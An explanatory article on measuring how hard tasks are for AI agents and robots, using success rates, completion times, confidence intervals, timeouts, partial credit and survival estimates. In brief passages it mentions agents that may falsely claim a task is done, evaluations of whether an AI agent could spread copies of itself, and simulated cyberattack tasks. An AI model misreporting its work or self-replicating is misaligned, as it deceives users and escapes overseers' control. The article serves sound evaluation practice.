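# Rating how hard a task is for an agent: success rate, completion time and how to use them together

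## What a difficulty rating for an agent measures

In artificial intelligence and robotics, an agent is a system that observes its surroundings, acts, observes the result and acts again until it finishes or someone stops it. Examples include a robot arm that folds shirts and a language model that operates a desktop computer. People who build and test agents often need to say how hard a task is for one of them. They usually work from a log of attempts, which records the task, whether the agent succeeded and how long it took. From this log, they have to judge which of two tasks is harder.

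An agent's log gives, with almost no extra work, both the share of attempts that succeeded and the time the successful ones took. Builders of benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks for testing agents) rely on both measures. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (Krsteski and Meyer, 2026) lists success rates, rewards, step counts and elapsed time among the usual signals of difficulty, with human completion time as the "gold standard". These signals can rank the same tasks differently, and an average can hide important differences.

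### Tasks, trials and clocks

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers, defines a task as a single test with defined inputs and success criteria, and a trial as one attempt at it. *Do AI Agents Know When a Task Is Simple?* (2026) represents a task as a triple τ = (q, E, V), where q is the instruction, E the environment and V a check that returns success or failure. It defines the cost of a trial separately, as a weighted sum of elapsed time, tool calls, files read in full and tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes). These definitions do not link success, which V determines, to time, which is part of the cost.

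An agent's results vary from one trial to the next, so a single trial gives little information about a task's difficulty. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) ran a coding agent five times in each of many fixed setups. In 42% of the setups, the agent finished some runs but not others.

Each trial begins from a starting condition, which is a particular layout, saved state or random seed. In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024) tested a shirt-folding robot from four starting layouts, and it succeeded in 13 of 20 trials. After the lab was reorganised, they tested it again from the same layouts, and it succeeded in 0 of 8. Because the layouts matched, they could suspect that something else in the room had changed. If they had recorded only "fold shirt" for each trial, they might have blamed an unlucky set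 of layouts.

The scorer, which can be a test script, a person or another model, decides whether a trial met the criterion. Human scorers can disagree about the same trial. Kress-Gazit and colleagues recall that three of them watched a robot pour ice into a sink, hesitate with the cup above the table, then put it down and tip it over. Two called that a failure and the third called it a success. A scorer also has to check the actual outcome rather than rely on the agent's report. In Anthropic's example, when a booking agent says it has booked a flight, the scorer has to check whether the reservation exists in the database.

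An agent's success rate depends heavily on how strictly success is defined. *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) tested agents on 108 long desktop-computer tasks. The best agent scored 20.6% when only fully completed tasks counted and 54.8% with partial credit. *Universal Psychometrics Tasks* (Hernández-Orallo, 2015) argues that difficulty makes no sense until someone sets a threshold for acceptable performance.

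Once the evaluator has settled these things, the success rate is the number of trials that met the criterion divided by the total number of trials. Kress-Gazit and colleagues call it the dominant metric in robot learning. In *A Comprehensive Survey of Agents for Computer Use*, Sager, Meyer and colleagues (2025) want it to be the norm in their field too.

Completion time runs from the start of a trial to success, measured in a stated unit, which can be seconds, steps or actions. The choice of unit can change which of two setups looks faster. In *OSWorld 2.0*, Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 190.5 steps per task when it could take only one action per step. When it could send several actions at once, it averaged fewer steps (103) but more actions (481.8). These averages include failed trials. Someone also has to record when success occurs. In *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents*, DeepMind's Interactive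 Agents Team (2022) had people watch recordings of trials and mark the first instant of success or failure.

The timeout is the limit of time or steps at which the evaluator stops an unfinished trial and counts it as failed.

### Four tasks that two numbers cannot sort

A hypothetical robot that fetches objects makes ten trials at each of four tasks, with a timeout of 300 seconds per trial. Every failed trial runs the full 300 seconds. The reference time in the table is the shortest time in which this robot could do the task, given the distance and its speed.

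| Task | Situation | Successes in 10 trials | Time of each success | Reference time | Pattern of failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Near, clear path | 10 | 20 s | 15 s | None |
| B | Far, clear path | 10 | 120 s | 100 s | None |
| C | Near, cluttered | 5 | 20 s | 15 s | Every layout is a coin flip |
| D | Near, cluttered | 5 | 20 s | 15 s | Half the layouts always succeed, half always fail |

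A and B are equally easy by success rate. Time on successful trials puts A level with C and makes B look like the hardest of the four tasks, although the robot never fails at B. Most of B's 120 seconds is travel time, which an evaluator could correct for.

Reporting both success rate and completion time distinguishes tasks A, B and C, but it does not show whether B or C is harder. That depends on how much time counts as equivalent to a failure, which a composite measure has to specify.

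C and D remain identical on both counts, but they differ for anyone who has to use the robot. Retrying from the same layout is worthwhile after a failure at C but useless after a failure at D. D is a realistic case, as Kress-Gazit and colleagues found when they compared two versions of their shirt-folding robot, with overall success rates of 72% and 80%. Both versions succeeded every time from three of the five layouts and mostly failed from another.

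### Hard for which agent, and with what budget

Difficulty, as measured from a log, depends on the task, the agent and the time budget. The table describes four tasks for one robot under one timeout. Lowering that timeout from 300 seconds to 100 would reduce B from ten successes to none and leave the counts for A, C and D unchanged. B would then have the lowest success rate, even though the task itself is the same.

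"Agent" here has to mean a language model together with its harness, the software that gives the model its inputs and carries out its actions. Anthropic likewise treats the two together as the thing being tested. The harness can make a considerable difference to results. *Anchor* (2026) includes a comparison on identical tasks in business-planning software, where agents that wrote code did better, and at lower cost, than agents that worked through a screen. GPT-5.5 cost $5.28 per task as a coding agent and $17.65 in a browser, while Claude cost $5.37 and $76.88. The harnesses also differed in their tools, so the screen alone may not explain the gap. That hardly matters for rating the tasks, because the same tasks still took different amounts of effort depending on the harness.

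A difficulty rating also depends on what the user tells the agent. Wiedmann and colleagues gave their agent instructions ranging from the bare task description to a full recipe. In their main experiments, varying the instructions changed scores more than switching to a larger model did.

Human intuition is an unreliable guide to how hard a task is for an agent. XLANG Lab and collaborators evaluated five models on tasks that a skilled person could finish in under half an hour. Only 11.1% of these tasks were easy for the models, and 44.4% were hard. One obstacle was a pop-up window that moves around the screen. A person closes it without thinking, but an agent that works from occasional screenshots clicks where the window used to be.

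Krsteski and Meyer use a formula that makes the relation explicit. It is the Rasch model, from educational testing, and it gives the probability that agent *a* succeeds at task *t* as

P(success) = σ(θₐ − βₜ), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)),

where θₐ stands for the agent's ability and βₜ for the task's difficulty. Only the gap between them counts. An agent whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time, and one unit more of ability raises that to about 73%. Adding the same amount to every ability and every difficulty would leave all the probabilities as they were, so the scale has no natural zero. Krsteski and Meyer fix it by centring the abilities at zero. A task's difficulty then means its difficulty relative to the average agent in their data, and a different collection of agents would shift the zero. They also warn that βₜ can absorb things that have little to do with the intended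 challenge, such as an over-strict scorer or an environment in which nobody could succeed.

Hernández-Orallo tries to define difficulty without reference to any particular agent, as the logarithm of the number of computational steps it takes to find an acceptable way of doing the task, including the steps spent trying out candidates and checking them. The advantage is that a task could have the same difficulty figure for a dolphin, a child and a computer program. But the definition still needs a tolerance for error, and an evaluator cannot get the number of search steps from a log of trials. In practice, testers generally calculate an item's difficulty from earlier results on the same population, as *Complexity distribution of agent policies* (2013) notes.

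The budget is easier to overlook than the agent, because it is usually set in a configuration file. For language-model agents, it may be a limit on tokens, turns or clock time. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has a simulated network attack, The Last Ones, that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model tested could complete the attack with a budget below 30 million tokens. The models also needed at least 10 million tokens to solve around 8% of AISI's smaller cyber tasks. An evaluator who set a limit below 10 million tokens would have recorded all of these tasks as failures and might well have concluded that the models couldn't do them.

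Extra budget does not always help much. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), increasing the token limit from 1 million to 10 million on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, raised success by 11.7 percentage points on average, with a wide spread between models. On SWE-Bench Pro, a software benchmark, going from about 16 million to 30 million added 0.3 points.

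The effect of the budget also depends on the agent, so an evaluator cannot adjust for the two separately. Wiedmann and colleagues allowed their agent 5, 10 or 20 minutes. With the two smaller models, more time raised the share of runs that finished but lowered the average score of those runs. With the largest model, it raised both. They guess that an agent without the knowledge or ability to use the extra minutes continues with a bad approach until it has something to submit.

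*What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task* (2026) advises that difficulty should come from the problem, not the environment, and that tight resources create "a different kind of difficulty, and often an unfair one". That seems right for a test of whether an agent can work out an approach, but it is less convincing for a robot with a real deadline, where the time limit is part of the job. In both cases, a rating is hard to interpret unless the resource budget is reported with it.

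### What people want a rating for

A designer who orders a benchmark from easy to hard wants the order to hold for many agents. McFadyen and colleagues therefore used each task's median solve rate across models as its difficulty. The tasks also need to be spread along the difficulty scale. DeepMind's team describes how progress can appear to stall when agents have mastered the easy and medium scenarios and the remaining ones are much harder.

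A curriculum, by contrast, is a sequence of training tasks that get harder as the learner improves, so the trainer has to keep measuring how hard tasks are for this learner at its current stage. Krsteski and Meyer describe methods that use reward or success to pick tasks that are neither too easy nor too hard. The fetching robot's trainer would probably skip A and B, which the robot already does every time, and choose C. D would be less useful than its success rate suggests, because the robot already solves half of its layouts and has never succeeded from the others.

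When comparing agents, or versions of one agent, the most suitable success rate depends on the purpose of the test. Anthropic distinguishes capability tests, which should start with a low pass rate to leave room for improvement, from regression tests, which should pass nearly every time so that any drop stands out. Tasks A and B would suit a regression suite. Time is more useful when success rates are this high, because two agents that succeed at everything may still differ in speed. DeepMind's team compared how quickly agents finished the scenarios they succeeded in, and many of the better agents were faster.

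Forecasting is the most demanding use of a difficulty rating, because the rating has to distinguish between tasks that agents can't do yet, and their success rate on all of those is zero. Forecasters therefore often rate tasks by how long a skilled person would need. For each model, AISI estimates the human completion time of cyber tasks that the model would complete 80% of the time, and tracks how fast that time grows from one model to the next. For models released over the past year, the growth trend was about 60% steeper when AISI allowed 50 million tokens per task than when it allowed 2.5 million.

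## What a success rate shows and where it stops telling tasks apart

Success rate is the better measure to start with, because someone who sends a robot to fetch a cup mainly wants to know whether the cup will arrive. It also requires no timing beyond enforcing the timeout. In *SPA-BENCH*, a benchmark of 340 smartphone tasks, Chen, Yuen and colleagues (2024) describe success rate as the most common metric for smartphone agents. They also recorded time, but only for agents that call a commercial model, because the speed of a model run in a lab depends heavily on the lab's hardware. Success rates can also be compared across unlike tasks. A rate of 50% means that half the trials met the criterion, whether the task was folding a shirt or filing an expense claim. Completion times are harder to compare, because forty seconds might be slow for folding the shirt but impossibly fast for filing the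 claim.

A success rate describes only the starting conditions the evaluator tested. In *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues (2026) wrote a script of about one megabyte that repeats the clicks and keystrokes from a leading model's successful runs without looking at the screen. On the original OSWorld, where each task begins from the same state every time, the script scored 71.1% and the model 70.6%. On a benchmark that varies the data, the visual theme and the opening screen, the script scored 6.9% and the model 45.7%. A task with one fixed starting state can therefore look easy for an agent that could not do it from any other starting state.

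### Ties at the ceiling and the floor

Tasks A and B tie at 100%, although B takes the robot six times as long. If only failures matter, the tie may be correct. But two tasks can also differ in reliability when the agent succeeds ten times out of ten on both. In the Rasch model, a task that an agent completes 99% of the time lies 4.6 units below the agent's ability, and one that it completes 99.9% of the time lies 6.9 units below. The difference of 2.3 units is the same as between a 50% task and a 91% task. Yet the agent would succeed in all ten trials about 90% of the time on the harder task and 99% of the time on the easier one, so both would usually score 100%. Similarly, tasks with success rates of 1% and 0.1% would usually both score 0%.

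Robot benchmarks saturate quickly. *How Much Has Embodied AI Progressed?* (2026) counts a benchmark as saturated when the best policy (the program that turns a robot's observations into movements) can be expected to succeed at least half the time on 90% of the tasks. This is a loose definition, since a policy that succeeds half the time can still improve. By this standard, LIBERO, SimplerEnv and RoboTwin 2.0 are all saturated, and the parts that were hard at release took between 7 and 21 months to saturate. The exception so far is RoboDojo, where the share of tasks on which the best policy succeeds at least half the time rose from 11% to 44% in the first four months.

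When success rates are close to the maximum, completion time can still show differences that success rate no longer shows. *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$* (2025) describes a robot policy that learns from its own practice. Its success rate at folding T-shirts and shorts was already close to the maximum after an early stage of training, but the final version completed significantly more successful runs per hour. Because so few failures were left to remove, most of that gain must have come from speed.

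### How many trials separate two tasks

When a success rate isn't close to 0% or 100%, the main difficulty is chance. The robot succeeded in five of ten trials at C, but another ten might have given three successes or seven. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that would include the true success rate in at least 95% of repeated experiments.

The exact version is called Clopper–Pearson. Its lower limit is the lowest true rate at which a result at least this good would turn up at least 2.5% of the time, and its upper limit is the highest true rate at which a result at least this bad would turn up that often. After ten successes in ten trials, the lower limit is the value of p for which p¹⁰ = 0.025, or about 0.69. The robot's perfect record at A is therefore compatible with a true success rate from 69% to 100%. For five successes in ten trials, the range is 19% to 81%.

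Evaluators often use a simpler formula, p̂ ± 1.96 √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), where p̂ is the observed rate and n the number of trials. As D'Oro and colleagues point out, its width shrinks to zero when every trial succeeds or every trial fails, which would imply that ten trials had settled the matter. They recommend the Wilson interval, with z = 1.96:

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

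The Wilson interval pulls the estimate towards 50% and keeps some width even when every trial succeeds or every trial fails. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) lists the interval for every possible result of ten trials, and four of those results are enough to show how the methods differ.

| Successes | Simple formula | Exact | Wilson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 31% | 0% to 28% |
| 5 of 10 | 19% to 81% | 19% to 81% | 24% to 76% |
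| 9 of 10 | 71% to 109% | 55% to 99.7% | 60% to 98% |
| 10 of 10 | 100% to 100% | 69% to 100% | 72% to 100% |

Ten trials per task are just about enough to tell a perfect record from one with five failures, so the data can separate A and C even though their exact intervals overlap between 69% and 81%. If the two tasks were equally hard and five of the twenty trials were bound to fail, the chance that all five failures would fall on the same task would be about 3%.

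Smaller differences need far more. For a test at the usual 5% significance level with an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the number of trials needed at each task is roughly

n ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

Telling a task with a 50% success rate from one with an 80% rate takes about 36 trials of each. For 60% against 70%, the formula gives 353 trials of each, close to the 356 that *Physical AI* (2026) reports from a slightly different calculation. Because the formula squares the gap between the two rates, halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of trials needed. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulated benchmark that runs ten trials per task, advises treating its per-task scores as coarse indicators and recommends at least 100 trials for claims about single tasks.

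Even these figures assume that trials are independent. *Physical AI* notes that robot trials often share an operator, a setup or one long session. Tasks inside the same application also share menus and layouts. D is an extreme case because each layout always gives the same result, so five trials on each of two layouts would reveal no more about D's overall rate than one trial on each.

### Every success rate contains a time limit

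Whether B is harder than C depends on the timeout, so more trials would not settle it. The agent succeeds more often on B than on C within 300 seconds, but less often within 100 seconds. Both rankings are right, but if a table gives only "success rate" without the timeout, readers have to guess which one applies.

Guo, Ren and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters in *The Relative Value of Demonstration Data*. In their simulated Square task, a robot arm places a square nut on a rod. They trained some policies to imitate experienced human operators and others to imitate inexperienced ones, who were slower. The benchmark's standard limit is 25 seconds, but 13 of the 100 recordings by the inexperienced operators run longer, so the limit would count some of the demonstrations used for training as failures. Guo and colleagues ran each trial until its first success or for 200 seconds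 and recorded when success came, so they could rescore the same trials under any shorter limit.

With 100 demonstrations to learn from, the policies trained on inexperienced operators succeeded in 35% of trials within 25 seconds, compared with 55% for the others. Within 100 seconds, the rates were 52% and 57%. The gap shrank from 20 percentage points to 5, so most of the gap at 25 seconds came from slower successes. The rates at 100 seconds were close even though the policies trained on inexperienced operators were clearly slower, with 26% fewer successes per unit of running time.

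Late finishes don't always explain a gap in success rate. Guo and colleagues repeated the comparison on a task called Can, in which the arm moves a can from one bin to another. Raising the time limit from 25 to 100 seconds removed only about a quarter of the difference between the two groups (measured by how many demonstrations each needed for equal success), compared with three quarters on Square. An evaluator has to test a longer limit to find out how much of a gap is due to late finishes.

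A policy's success rate can also rise without any improvement in its decisions. *Retiming Robot Demonstrations with a Learned Speed Prior* (2026) sped up an existing policy's movements on RoboLab's 120 tasks, each of which has a time limit. Success rose from 46.2% at normal speed to a peak of 53.3% at 1.9 times normal speed.

Letting trials run long and reporting S(T) at several limits avoids most of this problem. *LIBERO-Industry* (2026), a benchmark of robot work at a moving conveyor, publishes the curve of success against deadline for each task and fixes the list of deadlines before anyone compares policies. Otherwise, an evaluator could often determine which policy won by choosing the deadline afterwards. When two tasks' curves cross, as B's and C's do, their order of difficulty changes with the deadline, so no single success rate can represent it.

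If rerunning with a longer limit costs too much, the log should at least record why each trial ended. *AM-Bench* (2026) found that the Codex harness had a success rate 1.5 percentage points higher than the OpenClaw harness. Codex had 5.9 points more timeouts and 3.4 points more runs that finished but broke a rule, but 10.9 points fewer failures of other kinds. A longer limit might reduce the timeouts but wouldn't prevent the broken rules. Chen and colleagues also flag trials in which the agent had already completed the task but kept going until it hit the step limit. They sensibly count these as successes, since the agent's only mistake was failing to stop.

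### Step budgets and partial credit in OSWorld 2.0

Tests of agents that operate computers often limit the number of steps. OSWorld 2.0, released in June 2026, tests agents on 108 tasks with limits of 150, 300 and 500 steps. The tasks run across desktop programs and 31 imitation websites, including an email service and a bank, and in some of them new messages change the requirements while the agent works. A script checks the final state of the computer against an average of 27 weighted checkpoints per task, in no fixed order. The binary completion score is the share of tasks in which every checkpoint passes, and the partial score is the average credit per task.

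The *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard hosted by the data company Snorkel AI lists binary completion and partial scores for several models at each budget. Each cell below gives the two scores in that order.

| Model | 150 steps | 300 steps | 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 13% / 46.7% | 13% / 49.5% | 13% / 49.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, one action per step | 4.6% / 20.3% | 13% / 39.8% | 13.9% / 49.1% |
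| Claude Sonnet 4.6, one action per step | 4.6% / 20.0% | 6.5% / 35.8% | 8.3% / 41.5% |
| MiniMax M3 | 1.9% / 8.2% | 3.7% / 16.6% | 4.6% / 22.3% |
| Kimi 2.6 | 1.9% / 7.1% | 4.6% / 14.4% | 4.6% / 22.1% |

With a limit of 150 steps, GPT-5.5 completes almost three times as many tasks as Claude Opus 4.7, but Opus is slightly ahead when the limit is 500. That reversal could be due to chance, because Opus leads by only about one task and GPT-5.5's 14 completed tasks out of 108 have a Wilson interval of roughly 8% to 21%. Opus's rise from 4.6% to 13.9% is harder to attribute to chance. With the 500-step limit, it used 318 steps on average, so a limit of 150 must have cut off a large share of its runs. GPT-5.5 sends several actions in one step and used only 95 steps on average, so the 150-step limit restricted it much less.

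Agents have improved quickly since the benchmark's release, when Claude Opus 4.8 led with 20.6% completion and a 54.8% partial score. Snorkel AI's leaderboard now lists Claude Opus 5 at 44.33% completion and a 77.67% partial score.

XLANG Lab added partial credit because pass-or-fail scoring gives the same zero to an agent that does nothing useful and to one that misses only a final check. At 300 steps, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 tie at 13% completion, but their partial scores are 49.5% and 39.8%. Partial credit can also separate tasks with success rates at or near zero, and XLANG Lab used average partial scores across five models to sort its tasks by difficulty for agents. Each trial also yields more information. In *Beyond Binary Success*, Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026) could tell competing robot policies apart sooner by scoring task progress than by scoring only success or failure.

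An average partial score is harder to interpret than a success rate. An average of 50% could come from a task that the agent always half finishes, or from one that it finishes in half the trials and never starts in the rest. The first task has a success rate of zero and the second has a success rate of 50%. The score also depends on how the designer divided the task and weighted the pieces. If most of the checkpoints cover routine steps and one covers the hard part, an agent can earn most of the credit without doing the hard part.

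In OSWorld 2.0, the partial and binary scores rank two agents differently. When Opus 4.7 could send several actions at once, its partial score at 500 steps was 48.9%, just below GPT-5.5's 49.5%, but it completed 18.2% of the tasks against GPT-5.5's 13.0%. *OSWorld 2.0* concludes that strong agents all make partial progress easily and differ mainly in how often they finish the task. The binary score is the relevant one for a user who needs an expense claim submitted, while the partial score is more useful to a developer who wants to know whether a failing agent is getting closer to finishing.

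Reports don't always make clear whether a score includes partial credit. OpenAI's model announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives an OSWorld 2.0 score of 72.6% at roughly 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% at about 75 minutes for an earlier model. Reporting the time alongside the score is good practice, but Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026) lists the 72.6% as a partial score, so the share of tasks the model finished could be much lower.

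### When every trial fails

An agent that fails all ten trials of a task could still have a true success rate of up to about 30%. After n failures and no successes, the upper 95% confidence limit on the success rate is roughly 3/n, so it takes about 300 straight failures to show that an agent succeeds less than 1% of the time. Running that many trials is impractical for long or expensive tasks.

Milestones offer a cheaper way to get an estimate. The evaluator divides the task into stages, measures success at each one and multiplies the results:

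P(success) = P(stage 1) × P(stage 2 | stage 1 done) × P(stage 3 | stages 1 and 2 done) × …

Phuong and colleagues used this method in 2024 on tasks related to whether an AI agent could spread copies of itself. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) re-examines their results for a task called "Implement paper", which had four milestones. For each milestone, Phuong and colleagues set up the environment as if the earlier ones were complete and ran the agent ten times. Two early Gemini models failed all forty of their trials. From those failures, they calculated an upper bound of less than 1 in 2,700 on the chance of completing the whole task. Getting the same bound by running the whole task would have taken about 10,000 failed trials.

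Much of that precision comes from assumptions. Phuong and colleagues began by assuming that every success rate from 0% to 100% was equally likely at each milestone, independently of the others. Under that assumption, the expected chance of passing all four milestones is 1 in 16 before anyone runs a trial. After ten failures at each milestone, the expected success rate at each is 1 in 12, and the expected chance of passing all four is about 1 in 21,000. The published bound is higher because it allows for uncertainty. An evaluator could therefore make a task look harder by dividing it into more milestones. With eight milestones and ten failures at each, the bound would be lower still, even though the agent had done nothing different at any stage.

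The multiplication also requires the prepared states to resemble those the agent would reach by itself. An agent that starts from a tester's tidy setup may do better than it would after its own messy work on the earlier stages, or worse because it lacks what it would have learned on the way. In 2024, Højmark and colleagues reported that milestone estimates can come out below the agent's real success rate on the whole task. This could happen, for example, if the agent finds a route that skips a milestone.

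Time limits can cause an error in the opposite direction. Suppose task B has a 100-second timeout, and an evaluator splits it into driving to the object and bringing it back, each of which takes 60 seconds. If each leg gets its own 100 seconds, the robot succeeds every time at both, and the chained estimate is 100%. But the whole trip takes 120 seconds, so the true success rate is zero. A chained estimate is valid only if the stages share the whole task's limit on time or steps.

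## How to time a task when some trials fail

To time a task, an evaluator has to choose how to measure time and what to record for failed trials, which have no completion time. Either choice can change which of two tasks looks harder.

### Which clock to use

Wall-clock seconds are the natural unit for someone waiting for a result. But for an agent that runs on a language model, they include the time the model takes to generate each action, any wait at the provider's servers, network delays and the application's response time. The same task can therefore look harder when the servers are busy.

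In computer use, calls to the model can take up nearly all of an agent's time. *OSWorld-Human* (2025) timed two agents, Agent S2 and GTA1. Planning and reflection, which both require calls to the model, made up 76% to 96% of Agent S2's time on a task. Planning and judging made up 91% to 96% of GTA1's. Taking screenshots and carrying out actions took very little time. Rating tasks by these agents' completion times would mostly measure how much text the model had to process and how fast its servers were.

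Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026) tried to make such timings comparable in *cua-speedrun*. They ran every agent on the same virtual machine setup and timed each trial from when the agent received its instruction until it ended the trial or reached the limit. They didn't count the time spent preparing the computer or scoring the result. The resulting averages were fairly stable. Over five repeats of a 50-task test, GPT-6 Astra at low reasoning effort took 89.5 ± 2.2 seconds per task.

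Aggarwal and colleagues also record the agent's time and the environment's time separately, but the two affect each other. In a typical setup, two to three seconds pass between an action and the next screenshot. When they cut this delay to between 2 and 28 milliseconds, agents could end up slower overall. In one trial, GPT-6 Astra opened a "Save As" window and received a screenshot taken before the window appeared. The agent did nothing until it requested another screenshot 5.8 seconds later, which showed the window. An evaluator therefore can't work out how long a task would take on a faster machine just by subtracting the environment's time.

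*Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (2026) divides the time more finely. Its "loop time" runs from the agent's first observation to the end of the trial, and its "non-reasoning time" is loop time minus all the model's text generation. It also calculates a wasted share, which consists of time between the screen settling and the agent taking a screenshot, generated text that the agent discarded, and actions that had no effect because the agent was working from a screenshot taken too early or too long ago. If the wasted share is high, a harness that takes screenshots at better moments could make the task much faster.

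Counting steps or actions removes the effect of server speed, but it gives every action the same weight. On live websites, *MyAG* (2026) found that scrolling made up nearly 30% of an agent's actions but only about 11% of the time spent interacting with the environment. Waiting took the most time. A task that needs a lot of scrolling would look harder by action count than by seconds.

Token counts measure the model's computation more directly, and they can change in the opposite direction from both seconds and steps. Aggarwal and colleagues ran Gemini 3 Flash Preview on the same 50 desktop tasks at two levels of reasoning effort.

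| Mean per task | Low effort | Medium effort |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 33.6% | 57.6% |
| Time | 492 s | 268 s |
| Steps | 56.0 | 32.5 |
| Tokens generated | 1,598 | 4,125 |

At low effort the model generated fewer tokens but kept repeating actions that didn't work, such as trying to enter spreadsheet text through key combinations. At medium effort it used about two and a half times as many tokens but took much less time and far fewer steps.

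A simulator can avoid the problem by setting its own durations. In Zhang, Ma and colleagues' *ParaCook* (2025), language models plan the work of cooks in a simulated kitchen, where chopping takes a fixed time and walking takes time proportional to distance. The results don't depend on hardware, but they also leave out the model's planning time. A model that takes an hour to produce a plan gets the same completion time as one that produces the same plan in a second.

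Robot studies sometimes measure the time limit and the completion time in different units. In *Steering Autoregressive Vision-Language-Action Policies via Action Token Intervention*, Chan and Kao (2026) let people nudge a robot arm with a keyboard while its own policy controlled the details of the movement. In a drawer-closing task, they stopped trials after 800 control steps but reported completion times in seconds. The policy generates movements one token at a time, which adds a delay. A faster processor could therefore reduce the reported times without giving the robot more steps before the timeout.

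For most purposes, wall-clock seconds are still the best main measure of time, as long as the evaluator names the model, hardware and harness. Logging steps as well takes almost no extra effort and lets readers check whether a slow task needed more actions or just slower ones.

### Dropping failed trials, or charging for them

If the evaluator drops the failed trials, task C looks as easy as task A, even though the fetching robot fails half of its trials at C. The table compares dropping failed trials with three other ways of handling them.

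| Treatment of failed trials | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 20 s | 120 s | 20 s |
| Charge the timeout of 300 s | 20 s | 120 s | 160 s |
| Charge a penalty of 600 s | 20 s | 120 s | 310 s |
| Treat them as censored, mean up to 300 s | 20 s | 120 s | 160 s |

The mean over successes is useful for knowing how long the robot takes when it succeeds. It is a poor measure of difficulty, and it can get worse when the agent improves. If an engineer gets the robot to complete the layouts of D that it always failed, in 80 seconds each, the mean over successes rises from 20 seconds to 50, even though no trial has become slower. If each failure is counted as the full timeout, the mean instead falls from 160 seconds to 50.

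Researchers still publish times for successes only. Chan and Kao report the median over successful trials, because a few trials included long recoveries. On the drawer task, the robot alone succeeded in 10% of trials with a median of 74 seconds, and with a person's help it succeeded in 72.5% with a median of 42 seconds. Comparing these medians probably understates how much the person helped, because the 74 seconds covers only the 10% of trials that succeeded. If failures counted as slower than any success, the robot alone would have no median time, since most of its trials never finished. Timing only successes also gives no time for the hardest tasks, such as Chan and Kao's other task, swapping two sponges, which the robot alone never completed.

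Zhang and colleagues show the effect by calculating two averages. The first covers only the successful orders and expresses each time as a percentage of the maximum allowed for that order. The second covers all orders and counts each failed order as taking its maximum time.

| Model and orders | Success rate | Successes only (% of maximum) | Failures charged the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, all | 65.0% | 27.3 | 295 |
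| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, all | 45.3% | 27.6 | 389 |
| GPT-5, hard | 45.0% | 27.3 | 416 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, hard | 21.7% | 26.4 | 521 |

Across all orders, the two models look equally fast on successes, but DeepSeek is about a third slower once failures count. On the hard orders, DeepSeek looks slightly faster on successes, although the difference is within the margin of error. The successes-only average also doesn't reflect how hard the orders are. GPT-5's average was 29.2 on easy orders and 27.3 on hard ones, while its success rate fell from 80.8% to 45.0%. This is partly because the calculation divides by a maximum that is larger for harder orders. The larger maximum also inflates the average that counts failures, because each failure on a hard order adds more to it.

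Counting failed trials at the timeout therefore makes the result depend on the timeout. C's mean is (20 + T)/2 for a timeout of T seconds, which equals B's 120 seconds when T is 220. With a timeout between 120 and 220 seconds, C looks easier than B, and with a longer one it looks harder. The 160 seconds in the table is the average time the robot spends trying C with a 300-second timeout, not an estimate of how long it takes to succeed.

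An evaluator who thinks failing is worse than finishing at the last moment can record each failure as taking longer than the timeout, which in effect combines success and time in one rating. The time assigned to failures can also be too short. Zhang and colleagues had models schedule abstract tasks without a kitchen and scored each invalid plan as if it took 1.2 times the best possible time. Qwen3-Max-Preview's valid plans took about 13% longer than the best possible time on average, so an invalid plan scored only slightly worse than a typical valid one. A model whose valid plan would take 30% longer than the best possible time would score better by submitting an invalid plan. To avoid this, the time assigned to a failure has to be at least as long as the slowest time that counts as a success.

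Aggarwal and colleagues instead count the time each failed trial took. This fairly reflects how long a user waits, but it favours agents that fail quickly. An agent that gave up on every task after five seconds would have an excellent mean time, and readers could spot the problem only from the score next to it.

### A survival estimate, step by step

Recording the timeout as the time for a failed trial is simple when every failed trial runs until the timeout. But some trials stop earlier for reasons unrelated to the task, such as the lab closing for the day. Recording the full timeout for such a trial assumes that it would have failed, and dropping the trial discards the information that the agent had not succeeded when the trial stopped.

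Statisticians call such a trial censored. Medical researchers have the same problem with patients who are still alive when a study ends, and they commonly use the Kaplan–Meier estimator. Here it estimates U(t), the probability that a trial is still unfinished at time t:

U(t) = product of (1 − dᵢ/nᵢ) over all success times tᵢ up to t,

where dᵢ is the number of trials that succeed at time tᵢ and nᵢ is the number still running just before it. The estimated success rate within a deadline of t seconds is 1 − U(t).

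Suppose a robot attempts a task five times, with a 60-second timeout on each trial. Three trials succeed, at 10, 20 and 40 seconds. Another is cut off at 30 seconds because the lab closes, and the last reaches the timeout.

| Time | What happens | Trials running just before | U(t) afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 s | Success | 5 | 4/5 = 0.80 |
| 20 s | Success | 4 | 0.80 × 3/4 = 0.60 |
| 30 s | Stopped early | 3 | 0.60 |
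| 40 s | Success | 2 | 0.60 × 1/2 = 0.30 |
| 60 s | Timeout | 1 | 0.30 |

The trial that stopped at 30 seconds does not change U, but it reduces the number of trials still running from three to two, so the success at 40 seconds has a larger effect on U.

The estimated median completion time is 40 seconds, the first time at which U falls to 0.5 or below. The mean time of the three successes is only 23.3 seconds.

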